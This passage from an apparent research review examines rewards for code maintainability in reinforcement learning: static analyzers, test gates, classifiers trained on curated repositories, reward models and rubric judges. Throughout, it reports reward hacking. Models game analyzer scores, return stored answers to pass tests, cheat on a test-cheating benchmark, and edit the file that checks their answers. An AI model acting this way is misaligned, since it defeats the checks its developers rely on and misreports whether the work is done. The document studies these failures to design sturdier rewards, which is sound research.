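| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.57 / 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.22 |

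The paper concludes that the quality term did not reduce correctness, but OLMo, the weakest of the three models, lost more than a quarter of its pass rate. This is consistent with a reward that gives quality more weight than tests, because a model that seldom solves the problem can still earn reward for tidy code.

Ouyang and colleagues removed tests from the reward entirely, which did surprisingly little harm. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 88.4% correct to 85.4% after training on Pylint scores, compared with 91.5% after training on tests. Dream-Coder rose from 70.1% to 73.8% with Pylint, above the 68.3% it reached with tests. The paper recommends static checks as a strong alternative to tests, partly because running tests roughly doubled the training time of two models. The evidence for this is uneven, and Seed-Coder's result with Pylint beat its result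 with tests by only one HumanEval problem.

None of the models collapsed into writing empty files. The runs were short, at up to 719 updates, and penalized each model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, so they may have stopped on the rising part of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve. A cruder reward did more harm to one of the models, DiffuCoder, which fills in gaps throughout a program instead of writing from left to right. Its HumanEval score dropped from 65% to 49% when it was rewarded for any code that could be parsed.

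Ouyang and colleagues measured only correctness. Their study shows that a model can train on Pylint scores and still solve problems, but not whether the code became more maintainable. Such gaps are common. Kadam found that only 15 of 124 studies that tried to improve code through training measured any quality other than the one they targeted.

### Whether people see the improvement

An analyzer's own score cannot reveal reward hacking, because hacking raises that score too. Only an independent measure can, and two studies asked people.

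Robeyns and Aitchison showed annotators pairs of solutions to the same problem, one from the Qwen model trained with the quality term and one from a copy trained without it. Without knowing which was which, the annotators chose the snippet they thought was of higher quality. They preferred the quality-trained model's solution in 78.6% of 159 comparisons, with a 95% interval of 71.6% to 84.3%. This is good evidence that the model learned something people value from the reward.

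One of the published pairs shows what they may have seen. Both functions add up the items at certain positions in a list. The version trained without the quality term imports a mathematics library it never uses and catches an indexing error that cannot occur. The quality-trained version does neither, and it states the types of its input and output. Its opening check for an empty list is useless, though, because the rest of the function would return zero anyway. Another quality-trained example imports the same library without using it, so the training reduced these faults but did not eliminate them.

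In a harder test, Kadam used GRPO to train two of Google's Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, to write solutions that passed the tests and had no analyzer findings. Kadam then compared the trained models with the originals, using best-of-4 selection for both to isolate what training adds to selection. This method draws four solutions, drops those that fail the examples in the task description, and keeps the one with the fewest findings, weighted by severity.

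| Model and method | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, one solution | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B, best-of-4 | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained, best-of-4 | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 4 26B, one solution | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 |
| Gemma 4 26B, best-of-4 | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 |
| Gemma 4 26B, trained, best-of-4 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 |

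Training reduced the number of issues by another 6.3 per thousand lines in the larger model's code and 6.7 in the smaller one's. The analyzers used for the reward also contribute to this count, so it is not an independent measure. Cognitive complexity, which neither the reward nor the selection used directly, did not change by more than the margin of error. The language model used to judge readability and maintainability gave clearly higher scores after training to only one of the two models.

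The human ratings hardly changed. Kadam and an engineer at the same company rated a sample of solutions from one to five without knowing which method had produced each one. The trained models' code scored 0.07 points higher than the best-of-4 code, with a margin of about 0.26 either way.

Kadam's ratings had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the analyzer's issue count across the sample, so Kadam generally preferred code with fewer issues. Yet a large further reduction in the count made no clear difference to the two raters' scores. Over-optimization would produce this pattern, but the sample was small. It covered 110 solutions per model, so if Kadam divided them evenly among the eleven methods, the result for the trained models rests on about 20 solutions. The true effect could be anything from a slight decline to an improvement of a third of a point.

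### Why the two human results differ

The most likely reason is the point of comparison. Robeyns and Aitchison compared single solutions from a model trained with analyzer feedback and one trained without it. Kadam's baseline had already used the analyzer to choose among four solutions. That selection alone accounts for slightly more than half of the total fall in issues. It also coincides with most of the rise in the judge's score, which went up by 0.74 and 0.31 points with selection and by only 0.03 and 0.17 more with training. The first faults to go may be the ones that bother readers, and the later ones mostly the ones that bother the analyzer. (Selection also removed some solutions that didn't work, which could account for part of the judge's preference.)

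Robeyns and Aitchison also used different starting code, giving their models deliberately poor programs to improve. One program only needs to add up some priorities, but it also scrambles the name of every task category with a hash function and writes a log that nobody reads. A general list of bad practices covers many of the problems in code like that. Their models were also far weaker than Gemma 4 and probably made more of the obvious mistakes.

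Annotators may also have preferred code from the model trained with the quality term because it was more often correct. The term raised the Qwen model's pass rate from 57% to 69%, and the paper warns that some of its examples may contain bugs. In one published pair, the version from the model trained without the term sorts a list and then counts the items that are out of order, so the answer is always zero. An annotator who noticed this would reasonably choose the other version, regardless of style.

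Finally, the two studies measured different things. Choices between pairs of snippets show how often one version is better, while ratings show by how much. If the quality-trained version is nearly always slightly neater, most annotators will choose it, although its average rating might rise by only a tenth of a point. Both results can therefore be right. An analyzer reward can produce improvements that people notice, especially in weak code, but the improvements may be small and may stop while the analyzer's score is still rising.

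Best-of-4 requires generating four solutions for every task for as long as people use the model, whereas training builds the preference into the model once. Even if training achieved no more than selection, it could still take less compute overall to get the same code.

### What a test gate can prevent

The usual protection against empty programs is a gate. A solution that fails the tests gets no credit for quality, and a solution that passes gets its quality score on top:

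reward = 1 + λq if the solution passes, and 0 if it fails

With this gate, tidy code that doesn't work can never score higher than working code, which a weighted sum does not guarantee. In Kadam's review, the reinforcement learning methods that avoided a collapse into trivial code all combined the quality reward with some reward for correctness. But when no solution to a hard task passes the gate, the model learns nothing about quality from that task. And when every solution passes, GRPO cancels λ, so the quality score alone determines which solutions GRPO favors on the tasks the gate was supposed to make safe.

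A gate is also only as reliable as its tests. Kadam cites a benchmark for detecting cheating on tests, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. A function that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers will pass the gate, and it may well be short and free of analyzer findings.

Even when the model doesn't cheat, a gate lets through code that fails on inputs the tests don't cover, and an analyzer can make this worse. Suppose one solution handles a rare input with an extra branch and another leaves it out. Both pass the visible tests, but the solution without the branch is shorter and has fewer places where the analyzer could flag an issue, so it may score better despite the bug. This could explain why, in Kadam's experiment, drawing more solutions for best-of-n kept reducing the number of issues while both Gemma models passed fewer of the hidden tests on HumanEval+, an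 extended version of HumanEval.

The clearest warning comes from a method that involves no training. Kadam had models revise their code in response to analyzer findings, and kept a revision only if it still passed the visible tests and had fewer findings. Compared with best-of-4, this removed another 7.5 to 10.5 issues per thousand lines from the code of all four models tested, but the judge rated the result lower for every model. The 31B Gemma model's score on HumanEval+ fell by 9.9 points compared with a single solution, even though revisions had to pass the visible tests. The loss did not appear on programming contests held after the models' training data ended, so part of it may be specific to HumanEval+, which is probably in that data. The 31B model trained with reinforcement learning similarly lost 7.7 points on HumanEval+ and none on the new contests.

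A gate also does not stop a model from gaming the quality score with code that works. Pylint, for example, accepts comments that disable a rule. A training system can delete these comments before computing the score, but it cannot detect a meaningless docstring or a function split at an arbitrary line as easily. Kadam also cites a study of CORE, a system in which language models fix the problems that an analyzer reports. Human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyzer.

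### Stronger models have fewer findings

All the models trained in these experiments were small or medium-sized. Kadam also compared thirteen models available in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, without any special training or selection. The models that solved more problems in recent programming contests wrote code with fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (correlation −0.96). Contest results also correlated with the judge's score (0.90), but much less with the main measure of how efficiently the code ran (0.22).

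This seems to contradict the view that models write worse code as they get better at passing tests. That is partly because analyzers don't count most of the redundant checks that faul_sname complained about. The comparison also covers models on sale at one time, while the complaint was about a change over several years. Thirteen models is also a small sample, especially since they fall into groups. The three closed models solved 67% to 70% of the contest problems, the leading open ones 41% to 62%, and the three older or smaller ones 22% to 28%. The high correlation could come mostly from the differences between these groups.

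The differences in quality were modest, too. Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.4 issues per thousand lines, and gpt-oss-120b, one of the weakest models, had 29.2. Best-of-4 with a single Gemma model reduced issues by about as much. On a separate set of 470 Python tasks, 87% of Claude's solutions had at least one maintainability issue, slightly more than the 82% for the larger Gemma model.

If the trend is real, it could have several causes. Learning to solve harder problems may itself teach a model to organize code better, which would mean that quality improves with capability and needs no reward of its own. The stronger models may have trained on better examples. Or their developers may already reward quality, through analyzers, reviews by other models or some other signal, which would mean that they have already done what is commonly argued to be impossible.

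The small experiments give some reason to doubt the first explanation. When Yao and colleagues trained models on tests alone, the models solved more problems, but their type annotations did not improve consistently and their code for database tasks became much less secure. But the training was brief and the tasks were narrow, so the results may not apply to a much larger model. To separate the causes, a developer would have to train the same strong model twice, with and without a quality reward. AI companies generally don't disclose their rewards, so outsiders cannot tell which of the thirteen models, if any, were trained with a quality reward.

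## Classifiers trained on curated repositories

An analyzer finds only the faults that somebody has written a rule for. A quality classifier learns from examples instead, so it might pick up habits of good programmers that nobody has managed to write down. The proposal has four steps:

1. Developers choose a set of curated repositories, meaning code projects they consider examples of good practice.
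2. They collect about as many files from ordinary projects.
3. They train a classifier to tell which set a file came from.
4. During reinforcement learning, each solution that passes the tests also gets the classifier's score, and a higher score earns a higher reward.

Training a classifier on curated repositories does not require anyone to define maintainability or choose weights. Few engineers would call the resulting score a metric, so if the method works, a reward need not be an established metric.

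### What the score rewards

Let p_curated(x) be the probability of finding code x in the curated set and p_ordinary(x) the probability of finding it in the ordinary set. If the sets are the same size, the best possible classifier puts the probability that x is curated at:

D(x) = p_curated(x) / (p_curated(x) + p_ordinary(x))

The odds are D / (1 − D), and their logarithm simplifies to:

log-odds(x) = log (p_curated(x) / p_ordinary(x))

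Classifiers usually compute the log-odds just before converting them to a probability, so the log-odds are easy to use as a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), which used language models to search for better ways of turning a classifier's output into a reward, relies on the same formula. If the classifier's two training sets differ in size, the log-odds change by a constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

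Nothing in the formula refers to quality. The score rises with anything that is more common in curated code, whether or not it helps a maintainer. Suppose 90% of curated files and 15% of ordinary ones open with a licence header, a standard notice about who may use the code. Suppose also that 60% of curated files and 40% of ordinary ones have clear names. If the two features are independent, their contributions add up:

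| Feature | Present | Absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence header | log (0.90 / 0.15) = +1.79 | log (0.10 / 0.85) = −2.14 | 3.93 |
| Clear names | log (0.60 / 0.40) = +0.41 | log (0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 | 0.81 |

The header counts for almost five times as much as the names. In a GRPO group with one solution of each of the four kinds, the badly named solution with a header gets an advantage of +0.78, and the well-named one without a header gets −0.78.

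The header would soon stop affecting the ranking, because once the model adds one to every solution in a group, the ranking depends on the names. The extra header also does little harm. A cue that the model can keep increasing is more dangerous. If curated files have longer comments, for example, the model can go on adding comments long after they stop helping anyone.

The formula also gives more weight to rare features that distinguish curated files than to common good habits. If 2% of curated files and 0.1% of ordinary ones use a certain company's in-house library, using it adds log 20, or 3.00, to the score, which is more than the header adds. The highest-scoring file therefore contains as many of these rare features as possible, which makes it unlike a typical curated file.

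In theory, the usual penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model can prevent this. Suppose the reference model writes ordinary code, and training maximizes the average log-odds minus β times the distance from the reference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The ideal result is a model that writes x with a probability proportional to:

p_ordinary(x) × (p_curated(x) / p_ordinary(x))^(1/β)

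If β is 1, this equals p_curated(x), and the model uses the in-house library in 2% of its files, as the curated projects do. If β is 0.1, it uses the library in nearly all of them. Some training runs have no such penalty. For example, ByteDance removed it when training the reasoning version of its coding model, according to *Seed-Coder* (2025).

A simpler score would use p_curated alone and reward code for being probable in good projects. Sengamedu and Zhao (2022), in *Neural Language Models for Code Quality Identification*, built a code review tool on a similar idea. They trained a language model on 19,300 Java projects with at least ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and flagged methods that the model gave a low probability. This caught oddities such as mixed bitwise and logical operations. But the most probable methods were also poor, because they tended to contain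 repeated code, so the tool flags them too. Once a block of code has appeared, the model can predict the next copy almost perfectly. Dividing by p_ordinary should remove much of this problem, since a copied block is about as predictable in ordinary code.

### Which projects count as exemplary

The simplest way to choose projects is by popularity. Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues (2016), in *Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects*, compared this with a more careful method. They wanted to help researchers avoid the homework, backups and empty projects that are common on GitHub. They cite an earlier manual check in which only 63% of 434 repositories were for software development.

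Their tool, reaper, measures eight properties of a repository: architecture, community, continuous integration (automatic checks on every change), documentation, history, issue tracking, licence and unit tests. They trained classifiers on these measurements and tested them on 200 repositories that people had already labelled. The table shows precision, the share of selected projects that were engineered software, and recall, the share of engineered projects that the method found.

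| Method | Precision | Recall | Out of 100 engineered projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of stars | 96% | 27% | finds 27, plus 1 wrong pick |
| Best classifier | 82% | 83% | finds 83, plus 18 wrong picks |

Both methods are useful for their purpose, but neither detects maintainable code. Munaiah and colleagues counted a project as engineered if it resembled those of organizations such as Amazon and Mozilla or, under a second definition, if it was useful to people other than its developers. A project can meet either standard and still be very hard to change. Their tool uses documentation as evidence of maintainability, and it measures architecture by the share of source files in the largest connected group. A program in which every file depends on every other therefore gets a perfect architecture score, although it has almost no modularity in the ISO sense. Having a licence also raises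 a project's score, so the licence header example above is plausible.

Ordinary files mislabeled as curated do limited harm. Suppose they make up 18% of the curated set. Let r be the probability of a piece of code among truly curated files divided by its probability among ordinary files. The mislabeled files change this ratio to 0.82r + 0.18. The new ratio still rises with r, so an ideal classifier ranks all code in the same order, but with smaller gaps between scores at the bottom.

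A consistent bias in the selection of repositories is harder to fix. Projects with many stars may be older, have more contributors and follow stricter rules about headers and documentation, and the classifier will learn these traits. GRPO cancels any bias toward one kind of task, such as web programming, but not a bias toward one style.

Developers could instead select projects by their maintenance record. CCP, the share of a project's commits that fix bugs, cannot score new code, but it could identify projects that have needed few repairs. A classifier could then look for those projects' traits in new code. However, CCP would favour projects with few users to report bugs, and even a well-run project contains some messy code, which would also be labelled exemplary.

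### Evidence from choosing training data

AI companies already use such classifiers, but mostly to select code for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Better data clearly helps at this stage, though most of the evidence is about whether the model's code is correct rather than maintainable.

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 samples of Python code for their educational value to a beginner. They trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to filter a much larger collection. They then tested only whether the programs written by models trained on this code worked. On HumanEval, a small model trained on the unfiltered code levelled off at 12.2%, while one trained on the filtered code reached 17.7% in less than half the training steps.

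"Textbooks Are All You Need" includes two code samples that show what its filter preferred. The sample with high educational value is a tidy set of short functions with descriptions. One function is meant to calculate the distances between two sets of points, but it squares the first set twice and never the second, so the answer is wrong. The sample with low educational value is a class that sets the starting values for a text editor plug-in. It teaches a beginner very little, but real programs need code like that. A reward based on this filter would penalize a model for writing it.

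In *Arctic-SnowCoder*, Wei, Han and Samdani (2024) compared four classifiers for choosing code to continue a model's training. The best one was trained to distinguish high-quality synthetic files and solved programming exercises from random files. After training on the code it selected, the model solved 22.0% of HumanEval problems, compared with 15.9% after training on randomly selected code. Classifiers that were better at ranking benchmark solutions above random code generally produced better results on those benchmarks. Wei and colleagues concluded that data are high-quality when they resemble the tasks the model will face. By that definition, a classifier trained on benchmark solutions selects good data for benchmarks, but these benchmarks measured only correctness, so there is no reason to expect it to select maintainable code.

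The filter in *Seed-Coder* comes closer to measuring maintainability. ByteDance had a language model score 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Its instructions were to penalize very long functions, repeated code, blocks of commented-out code and leftover debugging statements. The experts in Schnappinger and colleagues' study also disliked many of these. A smaller model learned to predict the scores, and ByteDance used it to discard roughly the worst 10% of files from GitHub. The resulting models did well on benchmarks for writing, completing, editing and reasoning about code, but ByteDance did not report whether the models' code was easier to maintain.

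In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that quality carries over from training data to output. They filtered the data with an analyzer called Semgrep instead of a classifier, and it flagged 5% of 4.4 million Python functions. They trained one copy of a small DeepSeek model on all the functions and another on only those without flags or syntax errors. Both copies then wrote their own versions of the same 551,641 functions.

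| Training data | Functions with a flagged problem | Maintainability findings | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 5.85% | about 47,900 | 51% |
| Flawed functions removed | 2.16% | about 13,800 | 50% |

This study measured maintainability only narrowly, because just 16 of Semgrep's 686 rules concern it and most of the others are about security. The most common maintainability findings included method calls with missing parentheses, which are usually bugs, and "if" statements whose branches do the same thing. The study also used Semgrep for both the filter and the final measurement. This is less of a problem than it would be in reinforcement learning, since the model was never rewarded for passing Semgrep's checks. In a manual check of 400 findings, 98% were genuine. The fall in flagged problems is therefore probably real, but nobody tested whether the second model's code was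 easier to change.

### Why a good filter can be a bad reward

A classifier that filters training data selects from existing files, whose authors were not trying to get past it. If 1% of the files it accepts are junk, a model can still learn from the other 99%. But a model rewarded by the same classifier can find that kind of junk and produce more of it, just as models rewarded by analyzers produced empty programs.

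A classifier can be much less precise when it filters training data than when it serves as a reward. The scorer in *Seed-Coder* is off by 0.91 points on average on its ten-point scale. That hardly matters for discarding the worst tenth of GitHub, because a file rated 8 would still be kept. But a reward has to compare working solutions to the same task, which differ much less in quality than GitHub files do, so errors of that size could determine their ranking.

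Research on web text shows that a change of style alone can easily raise such a classifier's scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) examines three classifiers that select educational pages for pretraining, including the widely used FineWeb-Edu. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. All three classifiers gave the new versions higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages rose from below the usual threshold to above it. The rewriting model had no access to the scores, so a model trained to raise them would probably raise them much more.

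Part of the problem was the classifiers' training labels. Human raters scored the 100 pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, and on a five-point scale they gave an average of 0.77 points less than the language model that supplied the labels. ByteDance found a similar bias when it scored web pages about code. Shops and documentation sites got high scores for their neat formatting, while forums with useful discussions got low ones. ByteDance corrected this by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of site, which works for a filter but does not stop a model from learning to write in the favoured format.

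Some choices that make sense for a filter would be harmful in a reward. To select the best code for the last part of pretraining, ByteDance trained further classifiers on "hard negatives", files that resemble good ones but count as bad examples. These included files that had high quality scores but no comments or descriptions. A filter can afford to lose some good files this way because GitHub has plenty, but a reward based on the same classifiers would teach the model to comment everything, including code that is clear without comments.

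### Retraining the classifier on the model's own code

The standard remedy is to keep retraining the classifier during reinforcement learning, replacing the ordinary files with the model's latest solutions. This is adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. The model is rewarded for code that the classifier labels as curated, while the classifier is trained to tell the model's code from curated code. The method is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behavior. Here the classifier serves as that reward.

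Retraining replaces p_ordinary in the formula with p_model, the probability that the current model writes the code. The next table shows how much including a licence header, rather than leaving it out, adds to the log-odds as the model uses headers more often.

| Share of the model's files with a header | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | +3.93 | +3.93 |
| 50% | +3.93 | +2.20 |
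| 90% | +3.93 | 0 |
| 99% | +3.93 | −2.40 |

A fixed classifier rewards headers however common they become, while a retrained one stops rewarding them when the model uses them as often as the curated projects do, and penalizes them beyond that. Retraining also corrects for long comments, in-house libraries and any other distinguishing feature the classifier can detect.

*RLAC* (2025) tested retraining a critic on programming tasks, although only for correctness. The critic is a second model that tries to identify how a solution will fail. When the critic stayed fixed, its accuracy at detecting errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the coding model learned to exploit its weaknesses. When the critic kept learning, its accuracy stayed above 39%, and the coding model improved by 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 with the fixed critic.

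The closest trial to the proposal is Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained a model with seven billion parameters to repair faulty competition programs, using 22,000 examples with fixes written by people. A classifier learned to distinguish those fixes from the model's. Each of the model's fixes earned:

reward = D if it passes the tests, and 0 if it fails

Here D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the fix. With an ideal classifier, the average D over the model's working fixes can't exceed one half, and it reaches one half only when those fixes have the same mix of features as the human ones. At that point the classifier does no better than chance, so it no longer pushes the model in any direction.

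After training on both the tests and the classifier, the model repaired 65% of the test programs, up from 50%, and its edits were about as small as those people made. Training on tests alone fixed about as many bugs, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Training on the classifier alone produced small edits but did not improve correctness. The model therefore learned something from human code that it did not learn from the tests, with almost no loss in correctness.

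However, Damani and colleagues measured only the size of the edits. Small edits are easier to review, but they don't always make the code easier to maintain. A programmer can fix a bug by adding another special case to a function that needs restructuring. The demonstrations were competition entries, which nobody had selected as good code. No published study appears to have trained a model this way on curated repositories and then measured how easy its code was to change.

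In a separate experiment, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could also edit the file that checked its answer. Models trained on that check alone cheated more than 96% of the time. With the classifier added, cheating rose briefly, then fell to about 1%, and the model solved 60% of the puzzles properly instead of 20%. The classifier discouraged cheating even though one in ten of the demonstrations contained the same trick, presumably because cheating was much rarer in the demonstrations than in the model's output at that stage. This suggests that adding a retrained classifier to a test gate could discourage some of the cheating that the tests miss.

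Retraining the classifier means training two models against each other, which can be unstable. Damani and colleagues reduced this instability but did not eliminate it. When they used the method for writing stories, a classifier given the full text relied heavily on length, which made the model's stories swing between long and short. Training became steadier when the classifier was given only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone.

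The equivalent for code would be to remove known distractions before scoring, for example by deleting licence headers and running every solution through the same formatter. Designers would then have to decide what counts as a distraction. Licence headers are an easy case, but comments are harder because they can be either padding or the most useful lines in a file.

The method also penalizes every difference from the examples, including improvements. Suppose the model declares data types in 95% of its functions, while the curated projects do so in 50%. Declaring them changes the log-odds by log(0.50 / 0.95) = −0.64 and leaving them out changes it by log(0.50 / 0.05) = +2.30, so training will teach the model to leave out declarations that help maintainers. A model trained this way can become about as good as its examples, but the reward doesn't encourage further improvement.

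### AI-written code and small changes

A fixed classifier has a more basic difficulty with AI-written code because some faults typical of that code hardly ever occur in code written by people. In the experiment by Improta, Tufano and colleagues, the "if" statements with two identical branches were common in the model's output but rare in the human code it had learned from. Suppose one in 10,000 files has this fault in both the curated and the ordinary set. The log-odds for the fault are then log 1 = 0, so it has no effect on the classifier's score. The redundant checks that faul_sname described may be a similar case.

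Kadam cites a comparison in which code from AI agents was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects. A classifier trained only on human code would have seen few examples that verbose, so its scores for such code would be unreliable. The same problem may have affected the readability models that Sergeyuk and colleagues tried on AI-written programs.

Retraining the classifier on the model's own output largely solves this. If 5% of the model's files contain the useless "if" and one in 10,000 curated files does, the fault changes the log-odds by log (0.0001 / 0.05), or −6.2, a far heavier penalty than any in the licence header example. The retrained classifier is therefore the more promising version of the proposal for the faults people complain about in current models, provided the curated code is free of them. That condition is becoming harder to meet because recent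 repositories also contain AI-written code.

These classifiers usually score whole files, but most programming work changes existing files. If eight solutions each edit 12 lines of the same 600-line file, earlier programmers wrote at least 98% of the lines in each version. The differences between the solutions' scores may then be smaller than the classifier's error.

Some classifiers would miss certain edits because they score only parts of a file. The one in *Arctic-SnowCoder* can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so it scores the top, middle and bottom of a file and averages the results. A change between those excerpts doesn't affect the score. FineWeb-Edu, which inspired that design, scores only the first 2,000 characters, which in a code file may be little more than a licence header and a list of imported libraries.

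A good change also has to fit the project around it. Sengamedu and Zhao found that their general model of Java code wrongly flagged conventions peculiar to one project. After further training on part of a project's code, the model could predict the rest much better. In one case, its average surprise per token fell from 2.94 bits to 0.82. A classifier trained on other exemplary projects could therefore reward a solution for breaking conventions that the project's own maintainers rely on.

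Developers could train the classifier on changes instead of files. The classifier that Damani and colleagues used already works this way, since it sees the faulty program together with the fix. Plenty of data is available. *Seed-Coder* describes a collection of 74 million commits from 140,000 repositories, each with at least 100 stars, 10 forks (copies made by other users), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. ByteDance used these commits to teach its model to predict changes, but they could also serve as examples for a classifier. But acceptance into a popular project shows only that the maintainers were willing to take a change at the time, and many maintainers must have later regretted some of those decisions.

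## Reward models and language-model judges

Developers can reward maintainable code without writing a formula for maintainability. When maintainers accept a change, they imply that the new version of the code is better than the old one, although they may later decide they were wrong. Developers can collect many of these judgements and train a reward model to score new code in agreement with them. They can also use an LLM judge, which is an existing language model asked to rate each solution without this training.

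### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that each solution has a hidden score s and that only the gap between two scores affects which solution people prefer:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s_a − s_b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose reviewers prefer solution A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. Since σ(1.10) = 0.75, the scores in each pair differ by 1.10. Setting C's score to zero gives B 1.10 and A 2.20. The model then predicts that reviewers will prefer A to C 90% of the time, because σ(2.20) = 0.90. If they actually do so only 60% of the time, no scores fit all three results, and training produces scores that only approximate them.

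A neural network reads the task and the code and computes the score. Training reduces the loss −log σ(s_preferred − s_other). If the network scores the preferred solution one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred solution one point lower, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is almost three times as strong.

This gives reinforcement learning the single number it needs, so premise 1 is not an obstacle. The difficulty is now whose judgement the number represents. In the earlier export program example, suppose 60% of the reviewers come from teams that often add formats and therefore prefer the plug-in version. The reward model then scores that version 0.41 higher. The score reflects the majority's preference, even though every reviewer may be right about their own team.

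GRPO then discards the margin of the vote. In a group containing only these two versions, the plug-in version gets an advantage of +1 and the single function gets −1, the same values they would get if all the reviewers had agreed. A company that trains on its own engineers' comparisons avoids part of this problem, because its engineers work on the same code.

### Scoring against a rubric

An LLM judge usually scores code against a rubric. One might give five points for reusing the project's existing date parser, three for leaving no dead code and two for clear names. The weights are as debatable as those of any composite score, but a rubric can include requirements specific to one task, which a general analyzer cannot check.

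The most thorough rubrics come from FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped build its 150 tasks (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Programs check whatever they can, such as behaviour, formatting and the number of changed lines, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

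One task requires a single function that prints all the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. If somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. A blocker rejects this code, although no test could distinguish it from a good solution by its current output, which is the same.

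When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, at 34.3% on the main set of 100 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of solutions that clear every blocker. The score equals the pass rate multiplied by the average share of the rubric that passing solutions meet. If 40% pass and meet 85% of the rubric on average, the score is 34%. The six-point gap between the pass rate and the score understates the shortfall in quality, because code like the warning example fails a blocker and lowers the pass rate itself.

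Task writers had to test their own rubrics. For each task, they wrote a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and tried to get it accepted, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether the rubric would reject it. They also wrote four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%. A training reward needs the same checks, as well as rules about how the model reached its answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution.

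Each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task. At that rate, writing equally careful rubrics for the 1,438 problems that Ouyang and colleagues used in training would take about 57,500 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work.

Language models can write rubrics far more cheaply than people can. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), human reference solutions earned on average between 82% and 87% of the available points on rubrics written by three leading models. The missing points may reflect real faults in the human code, or requirements that the projects' developers never had. If most of them reflect such requirements, a model trained on these rubrics would learn to do unnecessary work.

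A rubric also can't replace tests. On one set of tasks in *APEX-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering work, Kimi K2 Instruct scored 75.0% on the quality rubric but passed 18.3% of the tasks. Grok 4 passed 36.3% but scored 46.4% for robustness. A reward based on the rubric alone would favour Kimi's high-scoring code even when it failed the tests, so a rubric reward needs a test gate, as an analyzer reward does.

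### A reward model trained on merged changes

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), the largest public attempt to build a reward model for code quality, draws its judgements from the history of GitHub projects. It looked for commits that changed a single file for a single purpose, and treated the new version as better than the old one. Classifiers sorted the changes by purpose: correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. A change was kept only if several language models agreed that it had one clear purpose. With pairs from other sources, the dataset contains more than 350,000 comparisons in eight programming languages.

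Paul and colleagues used them to train Bradley–Terry models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The user can state in the prompt which quality to score, so one model can rank the same two solutions differently for speed and for readability. The table shows how often several reward models picked the better of two versions, which guessing would do half the time.

| Reward model | Readability and maintainability | Correctness |
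|---|---|---|
| Themis 32B | 88% | 94% |
| Themis 8B | 86% | 92% |
| Themis 8B, trained only on readability and maintainability pairs | 71% | 77% |
| Themis 8B, trained only on correctness pairs | 62% | 90% |
| Athene 70B, a general reward model | 75% | 88% |
| R3 14B, which writes out a rating | 25% | 57% |

Among the existing models, Athene scored highest on readability and maintainability, but a Themis model about a ninth of its size beat it easily. The model trained only on correctness did little better than chance on maintainability, which is further evidence that the two are different things to learn. Training on all five qualities worked better than training on maintainability alone, although the larger amount of data may be part of the reason.

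R3 does worse than guessing, probably because it often gives both versions the same rating and a tie counts as a mistake. Paul and colleagues found that models which write out their ratings often produce ratings this coarse. Coarse ratings also affect training, because if a judge gives seven of eight solutions a 4 and the last one a 5, GRPO turns that one-point difference into a large advantage, even if it was a fluke.

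The 88% is weaker evidence about maintainability than it looks. Of the 1,499 test pairs for this quality, 1,371 came from the same procedure as the training data, though from different projects and later dates. That procedure kept only changes whose purpose several language models agreed on, which probably removed many of the hard cases. The label also depends on the assumption that a change meant to tidy the code did improve it. A scorer could partly succeed by recognizing newer programming habits, which are more common in the later version whether or not they help.

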